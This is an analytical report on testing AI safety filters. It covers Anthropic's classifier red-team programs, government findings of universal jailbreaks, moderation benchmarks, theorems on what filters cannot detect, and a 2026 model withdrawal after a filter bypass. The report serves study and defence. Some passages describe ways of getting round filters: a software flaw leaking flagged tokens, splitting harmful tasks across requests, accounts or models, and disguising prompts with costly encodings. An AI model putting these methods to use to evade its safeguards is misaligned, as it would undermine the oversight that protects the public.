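A provider that claims its filter stops a stated share of harmful content has to measure that share, and the result depends on who attacks the filter and how hard they try. The most detailed published tests are of Anthropic's weapons classifiers. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it paid outsiders to attack the system and reported where they succeeded. Much of the independent research consists of testing moderation services for hate speech and similar content on fixed collections of text.

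### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples. The team first writes a "constitution" that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse then writes requests and answers for both lists.

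The team varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, the team can change the lists and generate new training data without waiting for real examples. The allowed list is essential to keeping false positives low.

The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token, the output classifier estimates P(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given the first *k* tokens.

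A filter that stops an answer partway can still let harmful text reach the user. Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, and the system blocked 96.7% of them. For each answer that the output classifier had blocked, they then examined the text a user would have received before the block. In 117 cases, that text was already harmful.

### Paying outsiders to attack a prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programs that pay outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

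To grade the answers, the team had a model without safeguards answer the same questions and made a checklist of the important details. Another model then scored the participants' answers against the checklist. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant got answers to six questions across all of their reports. One report at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak because an error in the software around the classifier let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

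This is weak evidence about any filter a provider could sell, because the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The payment rules also gave participants no reason to seek answers more than half as detailed as the unguarded model's. However, many of the best-scoring answers exploited weaknesses in the grading, and their scores probably overstate their usefulness to an attacker.

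### The same model with and without the filter

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the HackerOne program:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Training to refuse | About 14% |
| Training and input classifier | 2% |
| Training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model rarely gave a harmful answer to these prompts, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The table also gives a rough conditional miss rate, which a provider needs when it combines layers. Adding the output classifier reduced successes from 2% to 0.5%, so about a quarter of the attacks that got past the input classifier also got past the output classifier.

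The team then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Of the artificial jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. Nobody attacked this version by hand for the paper, so the 4.4% covers only attacks that existed before the test.

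The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals mentioned earlier amounted to 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. That increase was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. A similar version that covered all four kinds of weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic, so the 0.38 figure applies only to a filter with a narrow subject.

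Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate risk from their results. They imagined a weapons project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. Each step has a 95% chance of success with full advice from the model and a 50% chance with half the detail. Based on their best participant's results, they assumed that an attacker gets full advice 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

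The chance of completing all 50 steps is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) with the unguarded model and about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰) with the filter. Most of this reduction comes from assuming that one failed step ends the project. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could ask more questions and recover from some mistakes, and they call their mathematical model illustrative.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The test had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal.

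Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer was good enough, while someone building a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. Even so, participants' failure over the first five days was a poor predictor of the result on the sixth.

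### Judging the request and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. Further testing had exposed attacks in which neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own. Such attacks can also make the model less competent. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the filter might therefore receive bad advice, but the difference between the two scores suggests that other attacks could do less damage to the answers.

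The team's first change was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request that led to it. This design used a larger model to check answers, so it needed 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers.

The team next built a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier sends about 10% of exchanges to a larger one for a decision. The small classifier can flag many harmless exchanges because each mistake only triggers a second check. Together with more efficient software and newer models, the cascade reduced the computation needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

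The largest saving came from replacing the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes. At each token, the probe calculates

*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

where *ψ* is the list of those internal numbers, training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

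A probe can react to a single odd token, so the team trained theirs on averages over 16 tokens. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which makes a probe a useful second layer.

In the final system, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted combination of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compared this production system with its predecessors:

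| System | Computing cost, older design = 100% | Attempts by red teams | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

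The production system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the exchange classifier and about a twenty-ninth as much as the older design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model, so a provider has little financial reason to filter only some of its traffic.

The evidence that the newer design is harder to break is less conclusive. Red teams made 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work. At the older design's rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four. If the two designs were equally easy to break, a result this favourable would still occur by chance about one time in seven. The questions, rewards and protected model also differed between some of the tests, which could have affected the results.

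Cunningham and colleagues found that the production system refused 0.05% of all queries. That count includes any harmful ones, so the false-positive rate is at most 0.05%, though Anthropic describes the figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Anthropic also describes it as an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares it with the 0.38 in the first paper, which measured extra refusals in a sample of conversations. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the production system does.

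### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Cunningham and colleagues classed a jailbreak as universal if it got answers to all eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and as high-risk if it got answers to more than five. An attack that got answers to five questions counted as neither, so the production system could have revealed a good deal of harmful information and still passed.

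This standard fits Anthropic's assumption that a weapons project needs many answers, and Anthropic says it designed its weapons filters to stop only universal jailbreaks. The same standard would be a poor test of a filter against cyberattacks.

The table also leaves out a universal jailbreak of the cascade. No participant in the paid program found one, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the program later did, with substantial effort.

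### What government testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI companies' safeguards by trying to bypass them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. It also says the answers obtained with these jailbreaks are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

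AISI still found that some systems had become much harder to break. It compared two leading models, released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in ten minutes with a publicly known weakness, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI credits extra layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers, and expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts.

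This progress was uneven. Some recent systems still failed against basic attacks that anyone could find, and models were often much easier to jailbreak on topics outside biology. Some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak at all. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The amount of work a company put into its defences mattered much more, so a provider cannot cite its model's capability as evidence that its safeguards are good.

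Seven hours is a short time for a determined attacker, and in February 2026 AISI announced that it could automatically generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI's tests measure how easily a model complies with harmful requests, not how much an attacker could do with the answers. But they do show that filters on leading models could still be broken at that time. AISI suggests that good safeguards can delay misuse while governments and companies prepare for it.

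### What zero successes can prove

The 3/*n* limit for a test in which the filter blocks every attempt assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of getting past the filter. The chance that all *n* attempts are blocked is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, at least one attempt would get past the filter in more than 95% of such tests.

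Anthropic's cascade had no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, so the formula gives an upper limit of about one success in 190,000 attempts. The experts outside the program still found universal jailbreaks. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but these were not. Attackers learn from each failure, so the thousandth attempt may be much better than the first, and once they find a universal jailbreak, nearly every later attempt succeeds.

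Counting people instead of attempts comes closer to meeting the assumption. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first program found a universal jailbreak, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3/183, or 1.6% per person. A thousand similar attackers could still include 16 who succeed, and any of them could share the method with the rest. In the public demonstration, which used a different version of the filter, one of 339 people (0.3%) succeeded.

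Using even the count of people to predict future attacks means assuming that the attackers will resemble the participants in skill, patience and motivation. A hostile government could pay for far more effort than a $15,000 prize attracts. For these reasons, the time that attackers of a stated skill need to find a jailbreak is usually more informative than their success rate per attempt. Clymer and colleagues' risk model also requires this kind of figure.

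The 3/*n* rule works much better for a fixed set of requests from people who are not trying to evade the filter. If a school collects 300 typical messages from pupils in distress and its filter catches all of them, the school can reasonably conclude that the filter misses fewer than about 1% of such messages.

### Independent tests of moderation services

Microsoft and Google both sell moderation services separately from the filters built into Azure OpenAI and Gemini. Tests of these services show which errors commercial classifiers tend to make, but the error rates they measure may not apply to the built-in filters.

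Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. They used collections of text that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless. The table gives their results for a collection of long public comments, most of whose hate speech was explicit, and for one that focuses on stereotypes and implied insults:

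| Service | Explicit: false positives | Explicit: misses | Implied: false positives | Implied: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

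OpenAI's and Google's services had similar overall accuracy on implied hate, at 67.4% and 64.4%, but OpenAI's missed more than half of the hateful text, while Google's flagged half of the harmless text. A forum for teenagers and a newspaper's comment section would have good reasons to choose different services, but the accuracy figures would not help them decide.

Some of these errors come from the threshold and not from the classifier's ranking. On a third collection, made partly of artificial text, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones. Yet it would score a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements but also flagged more harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing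 thresholds.

The services were also most accurate on text about women and noticeably less accurate on text about disabled, Jewish and LGBTQIA+ people. In one set of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. OpenAI's team had tried to correct the same kind of error in its own classifier by 2022. The services also flagged replies that argued against hate speech, so a filter can block speech from the people it should protect.

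*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, shows why a low false-positive rate can be misleading. Four models built for moderation raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models did. But one of them, Google's ShieldGemma, covers only four types of harm and missed most of the harmful content in a collection covering a wider range of harms. A filter that covers fewer types of harm will usually raise fewer false alarms. Likewise, a low false-positive rate for Azure's built-in filters would not show how well they detect content about cyberattacks, for which Microsoft has no category.

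### Performance in other languages

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as safety classifiers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For general safety topics, native speakers corrected machine translations of existing English examples. Native speakers also wrote new examples about local customs and taboos.

The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it separated harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. When models classified prompts, their average scores were between 5 and 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, with Tamil and Burmese the hardest. The drop varied widely between models. On general prompts, Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B fell from 93.9 in English to 90.4 in the Southeast Asian languages, while the newer LlamaGuard-4 12B fell from 92.6 to 84.6. A customer that compared the two models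 only in English would see a difference of 1.3 points, and might accept the newer model and get a much worse filter for its users in Southeast Asia.

Subject matter may be a larger problem than language. LlamaGuard-3 8B scored 56.7 in English on requests to write content that breaks local norms, such as misleading articles encouraging people to do something taboo. The test itself may explain part of this drop, because that set had a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which affects the score. The human reviewers also disagreed more about these examples. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not, so no classifier could have agreed with all of them.

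*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 moderation systems, including services from Amazon and Microsoft, in four languages used in Singapore: Singlish (a local variety of English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The systems performed significantly worse on this material, and results varied greatly between the languages.

The test was deliberately hard. About 22% of the original Singlish examples came from software that searched for mistakes in five existing filters, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. The test is therefore useful for finding weaknesses but unsuitable for estimating how often a filter fails in ordinary use. It may also be unfair to those five filters, since the researchers chose some examples because one of the five had misclassified them.

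Both tests give customers a reason to take Microsoft's warning about languages seriously, although neither measures Azure OpenAI's built-in filters. Microsoft trained and tested its harm classifiers in only one of the Asian languages covered by these tests, Chinese.

### Why most blocks can be wrong even when a filter is accurate

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones:

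| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of about 10,095 blocks are correct, which is less than 1%. For half of its blocks to be correct, the provider would need to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 100,000, roughly a hundredth of the original rate, without missing any more harmful requests.

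If the same filter were tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, it would correctly block 950 and wrongly block one, so 99.9% of its blocks would be correct. Hartmann and colleagues used balanced test sets like this, and about 77% of the examples in Chua and colleagues' test were harmful. Balanced tests are a sensible way to measure misses and false positives, but they cannot show what share of blocks will be correct in real traffic.

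Overall accuracy is even less useful. The filter in the example classifies 99.9% of the 10 million requests correctly, but a filter that never blocked anything would be right on 99.999%. A provider that publishes only an accuracy figure therefore reveals almost nothing about how its filter handles harmful requests. Customers need separate miss and false-positive rates, measured at the threshold they will use and on text similar to what their users write.

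Even when a filter refuses few requests, most of its refusals can be mistakes. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, the production system would refuse about 5,000 of 10 million requests. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. Outsiders cannot calculate the real share because they don't know how many harmful requests Anthropic receives.

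Whether so many mistaken blocks are acceptable depends on the harm the filter prevents. Interrupting ten thousand conversations may be justified to stop 95 requests for help with a biological weapon, but probably not to stop 95 rude jokes. In either case, a single block is poor evidence that a customer means harm, so a provider that suspended accounts after one block would mostly punish innocent people. Waiting for repeated blocks, as OpenAI does for most customers, reduces that risk, but less for people whose legitimate work may trigger the filter repeatedly, such as a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day.

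## What mathematics says a filter cannot detect

Testing can reveal a filter's mistakes but cannot prove that it will never make one. Several mathematical results prove that, under stated assumptions, no filter can get every decision right. These results are compatible with a coverage claim, because a filter can run on every call and still make mistakes. They contradict any detection claim that promises to catch everything. An outcome claim can be false even if the filter judges each individual request correctly.

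### When the harm depends on the reader

Suppose a filter has to stop anyone from revealing the time of a surprise party. If two friends have agreed that "the roses need water" means "eight o'clock", one can tell the other the time with a sentence that everyone else would take to be about gardening. A filter that sees only the sentence cannot detect which meaning is intended.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to prove a theorem about output filters. The theorem assumes that the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user gives it, and that the filter does not know which rules the reader can reverse. A rewritten answer counts as forbidden if the reader can reverse the rule, since the content is still there.

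For any permitted text and any forbidden text, some reversible rule turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The reader may know that rule and use it to recover the forbidden text, so the filter has to treat the permitted text as forbidden too. The only consistent policies are to block everything or to allow everything. The proof works for answers of limited length, so it still applies to real models with length limits.

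This means that no filter that sees only the answer can be guaranteed to block all forbidden content while still letting anything through. The practical threat is smaller than it sounds, because a rule made to fit one particular forbidden text is useless to someone who does not already have that text. An attacker needs a general rule, and a filter may be able to recognise the signs of one. Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not cover filters that judge the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

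### Programs whose behaviour no procedure can predict

Models also write software, and a provider may want to block programs that would do damage. Suppose a program tests whole numbers one by one for some rare property and plays a tune if it finds one. To block exactly those programs that will ever play a tune, a filter would have to determine whether such a number exists. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no single procedure can answer every question of this kind about what programs do. Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to filters that classify code by its behaviour.

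*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some procedure always finishes and correctly determines whether a text breaks the policy. A perfect filter would itself be such a procedure, and any such procedure could serve as the filter.

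If the policy is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. If a filter made only finitely many errors, someone could in principle add a list of corrections and make it perfect, which is impossible. For the same reason, a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

It is decidable whether a text contains certain banned phrases, but not whether a program will ever take a harmful action, or whether a message would lead a perfectly obedient reader to take one. This hypothetical reader follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory, so Amer and colleagues warn against treating the result as a theorem about people.

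Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no automatic check between an agent and a computer can block every dangerous program without also blocking safe ones, and that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that guardrails are limited, based on Gödel's theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

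None of this sets a minimum error rate, because the infinitely many misjudged texts may be ones that hardly anyone sends. Amer and colleagues show that, for any pattern of traffic, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks as small a share of traffic as one likes. Such a filter lets through the permitted texts in a finite set that makes up nearly all the traffic, and blocks everything else. The proof shows that this filter exists but gives no general way to build it. A provider can therefore report a measured detection rate of 99% without contradicting the theorem, but it cannot promise 100% for an undecidable policy.

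A low average error also does not limit the damage attackers do. If attackers make a share *α* of all requests, succeed with probability *σ* and cause a loss of at least *λ* each time, the expected loss per request is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*. With one attack in a million requests, a 50% success rate and a loss of at least £10 million per success, the expected loss is at least £5 per request, even if the filter never makes a mistake on ordinary traffic. A claim about outcomes therefore needs figures for *α*, *σ* and *λ*. Amer and colleagues recommend that anyone who sets a filtering policy state the error rate it tolerates, and the kind of use and adversary to which that rate applies.

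A filter can still enforce some rules about actions perfectly. If an AI agent may not pay out more than £500, a check that inspects every payment before it leaves, and can stop it, will enforce that rule. Nobody has to predict from the agent's code whether it will ever try to break the rule. This is a good reason to filter an agent's tool calls, as Microsoft has begun to do. Such a check does not help when the harmful act is handing over a text, such as instructions for a weapon, because it then has to judge the text itself.

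### When the filter is much weaker than the model

Providers prefer filters that need little computation because they run them on all traffic. But a message can be encoded so that decoding it takes more computation than the filter is allowed. If encoded messages looked unusual, the filter could reject them without decoding them. If they look like ordinary messages, it must either let them through or block ordinary messages too.

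*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for input filters. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied, and that the filter runs much faster than the model. A time-lock puzzle is a message that a sender can lock quickly but that others can open only after a long computation, which using more computers in parallel does not shorten.

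Under those assumptions, for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a matching source of harmful prompts that the model acts on but no fast filter can reliably tell from innocent ones. A fast filter that blocked the harmful prompts would block innocent ones at nearly the same rate.

Here, "much faster" means that the filter takes fewer than about *t*^*ε* steps when the model takes *t*, where *ε* is a constant between 0 and 1 (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Lecture 18*, notes on a lecture by Gluch). If *ε* were one half and the model took a million steps, the filter would be limited to about a thousand. A filter that always used a tenth of the model's computation would use too much for the theorem to apply, but it might still fail.

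The proof also uses a purpose-built model with a hidden mode that opens the puzzle and follows the instructions inside. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the theorem does not show that any given model on the market can already be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further, reporting that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system". The theorem proves that for every fast filter, there is a model that defeats it, which is weaker than proving that every model is vulnerable.

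Ball and colleagues can reasonably answer that someone who puts a filter around a model they cannot inspect needs the filter to work whatever is inside, so one bad model is enough to refute a general guarantee. This applies to a cloud company that puts its own filter around another developer's model, and to a regulator. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) concludes that government auditors should have access to a model's internals. The argument applies less to a provider that trained the model itself and can examine it, though training a model does not prove that it has no hidden modes.

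The 2026 paper also reports a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let 34% of them through. When the team disguised the same prompts so that reading them took extra computation, 66% to 88% got through, depending on the disguise. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% of the plain prompts and 78% to 92% of the disguised ones. Both are small filters from 2024, so these results are little evidence of how the layered systems that large providers now run would perform. They suggest, however, that the gap in computing power matters for ordinary models as well as for the artificial one in the proof.

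Ball and colleagues' separate theorem for output filters holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise because it shows only in the long-term consequences of an answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a firm away from certain clients. Content that an expert can recognise as harmful on the page, such as a plainly written recipe, is easier to filter. The theorem therefore weakens a narrow claim about weapons instructions less than it weakens a broad claim that a model's advice is harmless.

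These theorems rule out a guarantee that an outside filter with far less computing power than the model it guards will catch every harmful prompt, whatever the model. A provider can still make attacks slower and more expensive, use a stronger filter, or look inside the model. Anthropic's linear probe looks inside the model, so the theorems don't apply to it, but only tests can show how much it catches.

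### When harmless answers add up

Suppose a company keeps individual salaries secret but will give the total pay of any group of ten or more people. Someone asks for the total for a team of eleven and gets £440,000. They then ask for the total without one colleague and get £395,000. The rules allow both answers, but the difference between them reveals that the colleague earns £45,000.

Glukhov and colleagues described the same problem for AI models in 2023. A harmful task may consist of parts that are harmless alone, and a user can ask for each part in a separate conversation. A filter that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect the harmful task. But the attacker must still know or work out how the parts fit together, so a model that supplies the parts has not necessarily explained how to do the task.

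The parts can also come from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested this by experiment. A strong model that refused malicious requests did the difficult but innocent part of each task, and a weaker model with fewer scruples built in did the easy but malicious part. One test had 300 tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone completed none of them:

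| Weaker model | Best result alone | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The gain was large for Llama 2 70B and small for Mixtral, which could already do a quarter of the tasks. Jones and colleagues used another AI model to grade the code, and all these models are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The results still show why claims about detection differ from claims about outcomes. Opus never produced anything malicious, so even a perfect filter on its answers would have had nothing to catch. A provider could have truthfully said that the filter missed no malicious answers from Opus, but not that it prevented malicious use.

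#### The price of limiting what leaks

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns from a whole series of answers. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises from *p* to *q*, the leakage is

*q* × log(*q*/*p*)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but the second still leaves the attacker knowing almost nothing.

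A provider could set a limit *ε* on the expected leakage from each answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* answers then leak at most *kε*, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. In the salary example, that term accounts for nearly all the leakage, because neither total reveals much without the other. Limiting each answer separately is therefore not enough to limit the total leakage, unless the answers are unrelated in the sense the proof requires.

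Even in the favourable case, safety reduces usefulness. A filter can enforce the limit by answering only some of the time, at random, and otherwise returning nothing. If the provider wants total leakage over 100 unrelated answers to stay below 1, each answer may leak 0.01. If the worst possible answer would leak 0.5, the filter can reply only 2% of the time. Honest users who ask questions covered by the filter then get 2% of the usual benefit.

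A smarter filter may do better than this, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a general limit. Honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs enough from the forbidden knowledge, or if the answers point an attacker towards permitted conclusions. A toxicologist could therefore lose a great deal of help to a filter that may not affect an astronomer at all. A provider may still be able to bound leakage about a narrow subject, if it accepts that honest specialists in that subject will get less help.

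#### Requests from accounts that nobody can link

The obvious remedy is to judge a user's requests together. *Magnet* (2026) does this by looking at the capabilities a user accumulates over many sessions. It depends on knowing which sessions belong to the same user.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, consider a provider that does not know whether two requests come from the same person. In the salary example, the requests could come from two managers who never speak or from one person with two accounts. If the provider sees exactly the same thing in both cases, no analysis of the requests can distinguish the cases, however well the filter understands each request.

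A filter can provide some defence if the attacker tries only once, with a fixed plan. If honest users keep the same accounts for a long time, a new account that asks for a sensitive piece stands out, and the filter can treat it more strictly. The filter cannot block attackers more often than it blocks honest users if those users also arrive through new accounts.

Suppose the filter may block at most 1% of honest requests for such pieces, and an attacker needs four. If it blocks attackers at the same rate, the attacker gets all four about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). One independent retry for each piece raises that to about 99.96%. Sun and colleagues prove that, for any fixed low limit on wrongly blocked requests, the attacker's chance of success against even the best possible filter of this kind approaches 100% as the number of retries grows.

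They then tested ten defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. None stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of those honest requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second. An attack counted as a success if the attacker received every piece, which is easier than turning the pieces into something that works.

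The theorem assumes that the provider cannot link the accounts and does not control what happens to the answers. Changing either condition can restore a defence, so Sun and colleagues point to reliable identity checks, a cost for each new identity, and control over how people use the answers. A provider's claim about outcomes would then depend partly on how it opens accounts, as well as on its filter. The hardest cases are probably customers' apps with many anonymous users, where the provider may see only the customer's API key, and attackers who spread their requests across several companies' models. In the second case, no single provider sees all the requests.

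## What happened when the filters met real use

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale because it considered the model's filters strong enough. Three days later the US government objected that one of those filters could be bypassed, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its customers. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. The dispute was over how badly a filter has to fail before the model behind it is no longer safe to sell, which laboratory tests had not settled.

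### The release, withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model in April and restricted it to a small group of organisations because it feared others would use it to attack computer systems. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so its safety depended on the safeguards Anthropic had added. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. At launch, Anthropic called them "robust enough for a general release" but stricter than it would have liked. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*.

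Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells Claude, raised the alarm. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities despite its filter, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

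Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. The API then returned a "not found" error that recommended Opus 4.8. Under Anthropic's current rules, only a classifier block triggers the automatic fallback to another model, so a customer who has set up a fallback still needs its own code to handle a model that becomes unavailable.

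Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour that Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

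The 99% figure is the detection rate for one known technique, measured after Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch it. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or how much they varied. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes the figure as independently verified by CAISI. Anthropic says only that the government researchers at CAISI agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", which would include the filter that had prompted the order.

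### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic regards the bypass as a minor intrusion into its safety margin, mainly because weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of the single exploit.

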